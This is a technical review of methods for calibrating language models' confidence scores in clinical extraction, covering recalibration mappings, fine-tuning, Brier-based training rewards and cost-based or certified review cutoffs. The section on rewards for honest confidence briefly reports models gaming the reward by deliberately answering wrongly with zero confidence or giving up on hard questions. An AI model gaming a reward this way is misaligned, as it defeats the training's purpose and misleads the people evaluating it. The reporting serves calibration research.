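The simplest mapping is a lookup table. In the worked example with 1,000 smoking-status extractions, 0.95 becomes 0.85, 0.80 becomes 0.65 and 0.60 becomes 0.50. That brought the ECE from 0.11 to 0, but only because the corrected scores are the accuracies of the same answers. A fair test needs new ones. Suppose clinicians check another 500 extractions (also invented):

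| Stated | Corrected | Extractions | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap, stated | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 350 | 290 | 82.9% | 0.121 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 100 | 68 | 68% | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 50 | 27 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.115 for the stated scores and 0.025 for the corrected ones. The mapping changes neither the order of the scores nor the ties, so the AUROC is 0.62 before and after correction, and it likewise stayed at 0.66 on the first 1,000. But any cutoff has to move with the scores, because a cutoff of 0.9 would now stop every answer.

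If a model uses many different scores, a lookup table has too few cases in each row, and a curve works better. The usual choice is Platt scaling, given here as in Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*:

$$\hat{c}=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c)+b\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

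Here *c* is the stated confidence and *ĉ* the corrected one. The logit maps values between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 2.94, and *σ* reverses the mapping. Logistic regression on the labelled cases gives *a* and *b*. For the 1,000 extractions, the best fit is about *a* = 0.69 and *b* = −0.31, which turns 0.95 into 0.85, 0.80 into 0.66 and 0.60 into 0.49. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so software first lowers it slightly, for instance to 0.9999.

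Temperature scaling is the same formula with *b* fixed at 0 and *a* written as 1/*T*. It can pull scores toward 0.5 but never past it, so no temperature can turn 0.60 into 0.49. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated score should never get a lower corrected one. It gives neighbouring scores the same corrected value wherever accuracy falls as the stated score rises, so the corrected scores rise in steps instead of along a smooth curve.

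Shen compared the three methods on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 labelled questions from each of two public collections to fit the mappings. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of school science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, because the scores stayed above 0.5, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model's AUROC was 0.516, so a reviewer could learn little from the corrected scores beyond the fact that about a quarter of the answers were right.

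Zhao and colleagues saw a similar difference in Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions, where ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling but to 0.008 with Platt scaling. But correcting scores that are already well calibrated can make them worse. In the published results, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen2.5 14B on the science questions from 0.023 to 0.033, although Shen writes that it improved calibration in every case.

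### How many labelled cases it takes

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how many labelled items each correction method needs. They grouped the questions by type and number of options. To cut the average calibration error by at least 35%, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled items per group, Platt scaling 20, a lookup table 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 items per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error, 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling and 0.143 without correction. The counts are only a rough guide because their model, Laya, returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing a confidence score, and because a language model wrote and labelled the 1,065 test items.

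In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), two of the mathematics collections needed larger calibration sets than the others before the improvement became stable.

Testing a mapping can take more cases than fitting it. Khan and Misri calculated that a perfectly calibrated score would, by chance, have an ECE above 0.195 in 5% of 25-item samples. For their group of 681 items, the equivalent figure was 0.052.

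A random sample also contains few of the low scores that matter most. Among 200 notes from the worked example, about 140 would have a score of 0.95 and only 20 a score of 0.60. The observed accuracy would have a standard error of 3 percentage points for the large group and 11 for the small one, so the corrected value for 0.60 could easily be 0.40 instead of 0.50. Labeling 200 cases for fitting and a similar number for testing is a reasonable start for a clinic, provided it adds more cases with low scores.

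More labels don't help when most scores share one value. The mapping can only replace that value with another, so 700 answers at 0.95 become 700 answers at 0.85. Isotonic regression can make the bunching worse. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct scores from an average of 20 to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

Bunching can also break the fitting procedure. When nearly all the scores in one of Khan and Misri's groups were close to 1, an unrestricted Platt fit gave a slope as large as 79,820. With a slope that steep, a tiny difference in stated confidence can make the corrected confidence jump between almost 0 and almost 1. Limiting how far the fit could move at each step prevented this.

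### One correction for each model and task

Pooling different kinds of questions can hide errors that cancel out. Laya's overall ECE was only 0.073, but it was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. A single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, while a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. A clinic may therefore need separate mappings for fields such as smoking status and date of diagnosis. Separate mappings can change how scores from different fields rank against each other, so the overall AUROC may change even though the AUROC within each field does not.

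The same model can also need very different corrections on different material. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on a collection built around common misconceptions. With these temperatures, a stated confidence of 0.95 would stay at 0.95 on the science questions but fall to 0.58 on the misconceptions collection. Across the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling was workable, the average ECE after scaling was 0.157 with one shared temperature and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination.

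A random split of existing cases can't reveal this problem, because the test cases come from the same sources as the fitting cases. When Khan and Misri held out a whole collection at a time, the average error across groups after correction was 0.099, compared with 0.073 under a random split. The correction made calibration worse on two of the seven collections, including one in 12 languages. A hospital that adds a clinic should test its mapping on that clinic's notes before using it there.

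### Training a model to state better numbers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlike a mapping, it can change which answers get higher scores. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) measures how often a model's sampled answers agree, corrects that figure with isotonic regression and trains the model to state the result. The model then needs only one run to give a score that would otherwise take many.

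Cacioli tried a related method on Gemma 3 4B, the small model that had given near-maximum confidence to almost every trivia answer, and registered the plan and criteria for success in advance. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Each training example paired an answer with a confidence that rose in steps from 5%, if none of the ten answers were right, to 95%, if all were. As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

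This failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points, and the registered plan called for stopping the project. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not in the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training on the same answers with the confidence values shuffled gave 0.501, so the improvement came from the values. The model trained on the unshuffled values gave only 5% or 95% as its confidence, each about half the time. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3%. A two-row lookup table could correct both values. But accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training, and the result comes from a single training run that nobody has repeated.

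### Rewards for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training reinforces the responses that earn a high reward. Developers commonly reward only correct answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on questions that required combining several texts. On six other question sets, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

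They then added a penalty based on a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.70 costs 0.21 on average and stating 0.95 costs 0.27. With *z* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

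If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so choosing the answer most likely to be right maximizes the expected reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging a reward for sensible abstention over every possible risk threshold.

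Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the new reward lowered ECE on the training task from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, which no order-preserving mapping could achieve. On the six other question sets, the AUROC was 0.68 but the ECE was 0.21, so a clinic using such a model would still need to check its calibration on local notes.

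The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because a model rewarded only for a good Brier score can get a perfect one by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell to almost zero, and some models trained on such rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

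Doubling the Brier penalty while keeping the reward for correctness makes the expected reward *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On the hardest questions in one collection, accuracy was 21.0% when the reward was for correctness alone, 20.3% with the single penalty and 9.6% with the double penalty.

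Other methods vary the score or the training procedure. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score and trains the model to rate an answer it has already given. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies that reward to a clinical decision-making system. *ConfTuner* (2025) builds the Brier score into ordinary fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) combines a Brier-based reward with confidence the model states while it is still reasoning.

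### Training on medical images

*Just how sure are you?*, the 2026 study of medical image questions, adapts *ConfTuner*'s method to models that read images. The researchers fine-tuned MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B on 4,000 questions. Each question had four versions, which paired either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or substitutes. Each model answered every version ten times, and its share of correct answers became the target for its confidence. An extra term in the training objective required confidence to fall when removing the image made the model less accurate.

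| Test set, MedGemma 4B | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA, also used for training | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, the scores became very good at ranking answers but slightly worse calibrated. One likely cause is a term in this model's training that pulled confidence toward 0.5 and had four times the weight of the Brier term. Recalibration could repair those scores, but it could do little for the MedXpertQA scores, which still ranked answers no better than chance even though ECE fell sharply. Training also changed the answers themselves, raising accuracy on OmniMedVQA from 70.5% to 80.5%.

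### Replacing the single score

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list instead of asking the model for a confidence score. The model writes invented patient descriptions for each diagnosis, and software measures how similar they are in meaning to the real case. A diagnosis gains probability when its invented descriptions resemble the real one. The software repeats the comparison with a stricter standard of similarity each time. An even spread of probability across several diagnoses indicates doubt.

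The researchers tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on published case reports covering seven diagnostic classes. The method's AUROC for separating correct diagnoses from errors averaged 0.923, compared with 0.695 for stated confidence, 0.760 for token probability and 0.584 for agreement between repeated answers. The method also changed the diagnoses, which were right 96% of the time, compared with about half the time for diagnoses that came with a stated confidence.

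A simpler method did about as well when labelled cases were available. It picks the diagnosis whose typical description is closest to the case and corrects the score with temperature scaling. In a test with one of the six models, it used a fifth of the cases for that correction and reached an AUROC of 0.950 and an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.922 and 0.017 for the full method. The full method is therefore most attractive for a rare condition with no labelled cases, though it can take 15 to 25 seconds per patient. It also needs a complete list of possible diagnoses, so it suits smoking status better than an open question about what is wrong with a patient.

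### When accuracy improves and confidence does not

Training can improve a model's answers so much that its confidence scores become less accurate. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral Nemo to find listed symptoms and facts in medical students' notes, penalizing confident errors. They measured confidence using an adjusted token probability rather than a number the model wrote. Over five rounds of training on 100 notes, F1 rose from 0.819 to 0.986 while average confidence stayed at 0.84. Expected calibration error worsened from 0.060 to 0.147, but the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036.

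Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers, *p*, and assume every answer has a confidence of 0.84, the Brier score is (0.84 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the error from miscalibration, and the second is the error that would remain if the confidence equaled *p*.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, *p* | 0.819 | 0.986 |
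| Gap between *p* and 0.84 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| Cost of miscalibration | 0.0004 | 0.0213 |
| Remaining cost, *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.1482 | 0.0138 |
| Calculated Brier score | 0.149 | 0.035 |
| Reported Brier score | 0.087 | 0.036 |

The final gap of 0.146 almost equals the reported ECE. Miscalibration added about 0.02 to the Brier score, but the large drop in errors lowered it by more than 0.13. At the start, the reported ECE exceeded the gap of 0.021 because overconfidence in some groups of answers partly offset underconfidence in others.

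The calculated Brier score is too high for the start of training because the researchers gave partial credit. An extraction that earned 0.8 for a near match has a squared error of only (0.84 − 0.8)² = 0.0016, compared with 0.7056 for a completely wrong one. By the end of training, nearly all the extractions were right, so partial credit made little difference.

Abumelha and colleagues consider underconfidence safer than overconfidence in medicine, but a reviewer who took a score of 0.84 literally would expect 16 errors in 100 extractions and might waste time checking many that were correct. A mapping fitted after training could raise the scores to match the new accuracy. The researchers chose not to fit one because they would have had to take the labelled notes it required from an already small training set.

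## How a threshold such as 0.7 is set and justified

The right confidence cutoff, whether 0.7 or another value, depends on how often answers near it are wrong and on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the effort of checking it. The cutoffs used in clinical systems are rarely explained in these terms.

### In the prompt or after the score

A designer can write the cutoff into the prompt, with an instruction such as "give a confidence below 0.7 if the text is ambiguous". The designer can instead prompt only for a score and use code to compare it with 0.7.

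The prompt's instruction to score ambiguous notes below 0.7 partly defines the score. A model that follows it and judges "quit? per wife" to be ambiguous must give the answer "former smoker" a score below 0.7, even if nine in ten such answers are correct. Its 0.6 is therefore closer to an "ambiguous" label than to a probability, and a test showing that ambiguous notes score below 0.7 would mostly show that the model follows instructions.

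Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, wrote three such bands into a prompt for a benchmark on judging the quality of clinical trials. A score above 0.85 means correct, one below 0.6 means incorrect, and anything between is ambiguous. Matheson and colleagues instead told the model to answer when confident, without giving a number, so the model sets the cutoff and nobody can adjust it.

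Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues set no cutoffs in their prompt for the coronary reports. The prompt defined only 0 as no confidence and 1 as complete confidence, and asked the model to use the full range. To divide vessels into certain and uncertain, they took the median token margin in one group of patients and applied it unchanged to the others. A median is easy to reproduce, but it marks about half the vessels as uncertain whether the model misreads 1% of them or 40%. Llama misread 110 of 1,077, so even if every error had fallen in the uncertain half, it would have read about four in five of the vessels there correctly. The researchers used this split for analysis. If a clinic flagged cases the same way, most of its checks would be of vessels the model had read correctly.

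When the cutoff is set in code, a designer can try many values on the same labelled answers. Changing a cutoff written in the prompt means running the model again and retesting its calibration, because rewording alone can push scores across the cutoff.

### Reasons that published systems give

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for insurers that extracts facts, such as the severity of an injury, from medical records and other documents. The prototype applies a default cutoff of 0.7 to the facts from each document and again to the combined conclusions about each claim. The paper introduces this default without giving a reason for choosing 0.7.

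The paper reports that experts later agreed with more than 95% of extractions scoring over 0.85 and about 85% of those scoring from 0.70 to 0.85. It gives no percentage for scores under 0.70, stating only that they correctly flagged cases for manual review. That percentage could justify the cutoff, because 80% agreement would mean little changes at 0.70, while 40% would mean agreement drops sharply there. The evidence is also thin, as it comes from 20 synthetic claims on which two pharmacists' ratings differed by at least two points out of five in 38 of 200 comparisons.

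Other papers give their thresholds only as examples. In *Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification*, the component that interprets a new report needs a confidence of 0.60 in a low-risk case, 0.70 in a medium-risk one, 0.80 in a high-risk one and 0.90 in a critical one. A component that checks for bias always needs 0.95. Stricter thresholds make sense where a mistake would do more harm, but the article describes these values as illustrative and not validated. *Just how sure are you?* uses a cutoff of 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. It would suppress recommendations below that score because clinicians have to verify each one, and a confident wrong one may bias them.

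*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for governing clinical AI, replaces any label with "unknown" if its confidence is below 0.9. It describes 0.9 as a conservative default and recommends that each hospital tune it by task, risk level and unit while the system runs in the background without affecting patient care. *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (2025) similarly lets healthcare providers choose the threshold, raising it for safety or lowering it to get more answers.

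Clinicians don't agree on who should set the threshold. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed them about AI systems that prescribe drugs and hand a case to a clinician when confidence is low. No party got a majority, but regulators, independent clinical boards and other bodies above the individual clinician together got 59.5%.

### The cost rule

Two costs are enough to calculate a cutoff. C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns and can reject the ones they find doubtful. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *r* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches. Suppose for now that the reviewer corrects every error. Letting the answer through then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *r*, so review is cheaper when

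$$(1-p)L>r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{r}{L}$$

A cutoff of 0.7 means that *r*/*L* is 0.3, so an uncaught error counts as much as 3.3 reviews. If opening the note takes a minute, the designer has in effect decided that a wrong smoking status does as much harm as losing 3.3 minutes of a clinician's time. That may be reasonable for a research database, where one wrong entry among thousands changes little. It is hard to defend if the entry is used to calculate the HEART score and could put a patient with chest pain in too low a risk category. If an error counts as much as 20 reviews, the cutoff should be 0.95.

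The same formula shows what other cutoffs imply.

| Cutoff | Where it appears | Implied cost of an uncaught error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Child-welfare prototype, reading low-risk cases | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | Lieberthal and colleagues | 3.3 |
| 0.85 | Simsa and colleagues | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | *ClinGuard*; Vera Zúñiga | 10 |
| 0.95 | Child-welfare prototype, checking for bias | 20 |

These figures hold only for a calibrated score, because *p* in the formula is the real chance that an answer is right. If answers marked 0.70 are right half the time, a cutoff of 0.70 implies that one error is only as bad as two reviews.

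Real reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share *q* of them, a review removes only that share of the expected loss, and it is worth doing when

$$q(1-p)L>r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<1-\frac{r}{qL}$$

If one error is as bad as the time lost to 20 reviews, the cutoff falls from 0.95 for a reviewer who catches every error to 0.92 for one who catches 60%. If an error is only as bad as 3.3 reviews, the cutoff falls from 0.7 to 0.5 for the same two reviewers, and to zero for one who catches only 30%, which means no answer is worth checking. A less reliable reviewer should check fewer answers because each check achieves less for the same time. The errors still do harm, though, so a low *q* is a reason to improve the review, for example by showing the source sentence, before accepting the lower cutoff. The cutoff would fall further if reviewers sometimes changed right answers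 to wrong ones.

### Answering or abstaining

The cost rule assumes that somebody will check a doubtful answer. A model that can only answer or say "I don't know" faces a different choice. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), argue that ordinary tests encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They propose stating a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. Answering pays if

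$$p-(1-p)k>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

For a cutoff of 0.7, *k* is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3.

The same cutoff therefore corresponds to 2.3 here and 3.3 in the review rule. The 2.3 compares the penalty for a wrong answer with the point earned for a right one. Compared with a right answer, a wrong answer loses 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 points and abstaining loses 1, so the ratio is again 3.3. Flagging an answer takes the reviewer's time, whereas withholding it, if nobody looks for a replacement, loses the answer even when it is right. The designer of a system that withholds answers has to ask whether a wrong smoking status is really 2.3 times as bad as a right one is good.

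### A cutoff of 0.7 on the 1,000 extractions

In the invented example of 1,000 smoking-status extractions, a cutoff of 0.7 on the raw scores flags only the 100 answers marked 0.60, which contain 50 of the 225 errors. Recalibration lowers the scores of the 200 answers marked 0.80 to 0.65, so they fall below the cutoff too. The system then flags 300 answers, which contain 120 of the 225 errors.

The table gives the total cost in reviews, assuming that reviewers correct every error they see.

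| Rule | Answers checked | Errors missed | Cost if an error costs 3.3 reviews | Cost if an error costs 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 225 | 750 | 4,500 |
| Check raw scores below 0.7 | 100 | 175 | 683 | 3,600 |
| Check corrected scores below 0.7 | 300 | 105 | 650 | 2,400 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If missing an error is as bad as doing 3.3 extra reviews, correcting the scores first saves the equivalent of 33 reviews, or about 5%. The saving is small because the middle group lies just below the cutoff, where the errors caught are worth only slightly more than the reviews needed to catch them. Checking this group takes 200 reviews and catches 70 errors, which are worth 233 reviews. Checking the top group as well would take 700 reviews to catch errors worth 350.

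When one error counts as much as 20 reviews, miscalibration does much more harm. The cutoff should now be 0.95. All the corrected scores are below that, so the system sends all 1,000 answers for review. If the designer sets this cutoff but skips the recalibration, the system accepts the 700 answers with a raw score of 0.95, including 105 errors, and the total rises to the equivalent of 2,400 reviews.

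If reviewers catch only 60% of errors and catching one is worth the effort of 3.3 reviews, checking even the most doubtful group is barely worthwhile. Its 100 reviews would catch 30 of its 50 errors, which is worth about the effort of 100 reviews.

### Choosing from labelled cases

Many designers would rather not quantify the harm of an error. They can plot coverage, the share of answers that pass the cutoff, against the error rate among those answers, and pick a point they can accept. *MoBayes* (2026), a diagnostic system that calculates probabilities outside the language model, tests every cutoff from 0 to 0.95 this way, in steps of 0.05. The 1,000 extractions give only three points on such a plot.

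| Lowest raw score let through | Coverage | Errors among answers let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 22.5% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 19.4% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 15.0% |

A limit on the error rate can lead to a different cutoff from the cost rule. If the clinic tolerates 20% errors, it can accept all answers scored 0.80 or higher without review. But 35% of the answers at 0.80 are wrong, and the average stays within the limit only because the answers at 0.95 are more accurate. The cost rule is applied to each score separately, so it would send the answers at 0.80 for review even if an error costs only 3.3 times as much as a review. No cutoff on this score brings errors below 15%, so a clinic that needs 5% has to check every answer or find a better score.

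In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) chose a separate confidence cutoff for each kind of phrase. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5 7B to mark phrases in chest X-ray reports, one for anatomy and one each for findings that are present, absent or uncertain. The confidence score comes from the model's internal output values and is not self-reported. They tried every cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 256 labelled sentences and kept the lowest that reached a target match score. This score is the number of correctly marked phrases divided by the total of correct, extra and missed phrases.

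| Kind of phrase | Example | Cutoff for a match score of 0.85 | Cutoff for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | "lungs" | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Finding present | "effusion" | 0.91 | Not reached |
| Finding absent | "no consolidation" | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Finding uncertain | "possible edema" | Not reached | Not reached |

A shared cutoff of 0.7 would have missed the 0.90 target for all four kinds. Stricter cutoffs also reduced coverage by very different amounts. For findings that are present, raising the cutoff from 0.36 to 0.91 increased the share of marked phrases that were correct from 92.7% to 97.8%, but reduced coverage from 98.8% to 64.6%.

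The researchers then applied the cutoffs together to 255 other sentences, using 0.91 for findings that are present because no cutoff for those reached the target. A sentence passed if at least 95% of its marked phrases met their cutoffs. In the strict setting, 140 sentences passed, with a match score of 0.919, and 115 went to review, with a match score of 0.772. The cutoffs clearly separated easier sentences from harder ones, but about 8% of the phrases in passing sentences were still extra, missing or wrong by this measure.

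Shetty and colleagues estimate that this would cut the annotators' work from 510 minutes to 230, at two minutes per report. However, the 255 items are single sentences, and two minutes is an estimate for a whole report of four or five sentences. Both times are therefore too high, though the 55% reduction in items to check is unaffected. It is also unclear what happened to uncertain findings. According to the text, they all go to a person, but the results list their cutoff as 0.00, which would let them all through.

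Separate cutoffs can serve two purposes. In *RadAnnotate*, they compensate for scores that mean different things for different kinds of phrase. In the child-welfare prototype, they reflect the greater harm of an error in a critical case. Recalibrating the scores separately for each kind of phrase could also solve the first problem, but no recalibration can account for differences in harm.

### How the yield changes with the cutoff

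Vera Zúñiga also measured the effect of each change in cutoff in the emergency risk-score system, which asks a clinician to confirm critical facts when the recalibrated confidence in them is low. The counts below cover the same 1,200 synthetic cases, with a simulated clinician who answers correctly. Haiku's confidence scores are self-reported, and those of Qwen3.5 9B come from token probabilities.

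| Confirm below | Requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Errors caught | Requests, Qwen3.5 9B | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 9 | 142 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 989 | 19 | 763 | 6 |

For Haiku, all the tested cutoffs from 0.8 to 0.95 give the same result, so choosing 0.9 over 0.85 needed no justification. Raising the cutoff from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 971 review requests and catches ten more errors, or one for every 97 requests. That is close to the ratio expected from the cost rule, since a cutoff of 0.99 makes sense only if avoiding one error is worth 100 reviews. Most of those ten errors mattered little, as catching them raised accuracy only from 99.67% to 99.83%, which is two more patients in the right risk category.

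The same cutoff worked differently for the two models, although both sets of scores had been recalibrated. At 0.9, half of Haiku's requests to clinicians led to the discovery of an error, compared with one in twelve of Qwen's. None of the cutoffs changed Qwen's accuracy, because its few errors did not alter the final categories. A hospital that replaced Haiku with Qwen and kept the 0.9 cutoff would ask its clinicians more questions without improving accuracy.

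### Guaranteeing an error rate

The error rate on the cases used to choose a cutoff is usually lower than it will be on new cases, because the designer picks a cutoff that happened to do well on the original ones. In the 1,000 extractions, letting through every answer with a confidence of 0.80 or higher gave 19.4% errors (175 of 900), just under a limit of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. Letting through only the answers at 0.95 gave 15% errors, with a plausible maximum of about 18%. Only the 0.95 cutoff gives reasonable assurance that errors will stay below 20% on new notes of the same kind.

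Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied this idea to questions about medical images:

1. Choose a limit for the error rate, such as 20%.
2. Take 100 candidate cutoffs, spread evenly over the observed scores.
3. For each one, use labelled questions to calculate an upper bound on the error rate of the answers that pass.
4. Keep the lowest cutoff whose bound is within the limit. If no bound is, certify nothing.

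With 100 candidate cutoffs, some would pass by luck, so each bound must have a failure probability of at most 0.05/100. The chance that the chosen cutoff breaks the limit is then at most 5%.

Showing that the error rate is below a strict limit takes many labelled answers. If a clinic fixes one cutoff in advance and finds no errors in 59 answers that pass it, the clinic can be 95% sure that the error rate among such answers is below 5%. For the same limit, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' procedure for a single model requires 168 error-free answers, because it compares 100 candidate cutoffs and uses a more cautious formula.

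Researchers tested nine confidence scores on five open models, whose accuracy ranged from 31% to 72% across three collections of questions. One score was the model's own rating of its answer from 0 to 100. With a single cutoff for all five models and a limit of 20% errors, self-reported confidence certified no answers in any collection. The best of the nine scores certified 11.5% of the answers in one collection, 7.1% in another and none in the third. With a limit of 10%, no score certified any answers for all five models together, and with a limit of 5%, none did even for a single model.

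Those results are partly due to pooling strong and weak models. For each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, one of the scores certified between 47.8% and 54.6% of the answers at the 20% limit. For one of these models, the best score was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The researchers did not publish the same breakdown for the ratings from 0 to 100, so those ratings might have worked better for a strong model than the pooled result of zero suggests.

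Cutoffs set without a guarantee often exceeded the 20% error limit. A fixed cutoff of 0.8 was applied to two scores from specially trained classifiers. In 12 of the 28 combinations of score, model and collection where any answers passed, more than 20% of those answers were wrong, and in the worst case 72.3% were. Across many sample sizes and random draws, cutoffs chosen from labelled questions without calculating a bound exceeded the limit on new questions in 409 of 778 cases, compared with one of 210 for the certified cutoffs.

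A score with good calibration or ranking did not always certify a large share of answers. On SLAKE, the score with the lowest ECE (0.031) certified 7.6% of answers, while two simple scores based on token probabilities certified 11.5%. The share certified depends on how few errors there are among the answers with the very highest scores, whereas ECE and AUROC average over all answers.

The value of a guarantee also depends on how errors are defined. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), a compressed model handles a case if its score is above a certified cutoff. Each type of decision has its own cutoff and a 5% limit on disagreements with the uncompressed model, so the limit does not cover cases where both models make the same clinical mistake. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to mark the answers, so their certificates hold for its judgment and not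 necessarily for a clinician's.

### Limited reviewer time

Reviewers' available time sometimes determines the cutoff. If they can check only 150 of the 1,000 extractions, they would expect to catch the most errors, about 68, by checking all 100 answers with a recalibrated score of 0.50 and 50 of the 200 at 0.65. Each further check at 0.65 would catch 0.35 errors on average. If preventing an error is worth the time of 20 reviews, each of those checks is worth seven times the time it takes, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer.

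When errors in some fields do more harm than errors in others, reviewers should start with the value that has the largest expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, instead of the one with the lowest confidence. Here *p* is the probability that the value is correct, and *L* is the number of reviews it would be worth doing to prevent an error. A smoking status with a 10% chance of being wrong and an *L* of 20 has an expected loss of 2. A date with a 40% chance of being wrong and an *L* of 3 has an expected loss of 1.2, so reviewers can check it later, although its confidence is much lower.

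A higher cutoff can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. At a cutoff of 0.7 on the recalibrated scores, 180 of the 300 flagged answers are correct. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) warns that a system with many false alarms quickly overloads the people checking them, and suggests having a stronger model look at doubtful cases before a person does. In the cost rule, overload lowers *q*. If reviewers catch 90% of errors when 100 answers are flagged but only 60% when 300 are, they catch 72 of the 120 errors among the 300, instead of the 108 they would have caught at the 90% rate.

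### Few labels and changing data

Small samples limit how finely a designer can set cutoffs. *MoBayes* uses one cutoff for all diseases because its 50 tuning cases contain too few patients with each disease. For the medical image questions, no cutoff could be certified for the five models together with 250 or fewer labels. With 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, it helped to use half to train a new classifier to predict errors and the other half to set the cutoff, which raised one classifier's certified share of answers from 6.8% to 37.6%. For a strong model with few labels, it was often better to use them all to set the cutoff. With 500 labels, 48.7% of Qwen3-VL 8B's answers were certified this way, compared with 5.1% when half the labels went to training.

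Several facts from one patient also provide less evidence than the same number from different patients, because they tend to be right or wrong together. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted images instead of questions, so that the guarantee would cover new images, the 11.5% fell to zero. A clinic that labels ten fields for each of 100 patients has closer to 100 independent cases than 1,000.

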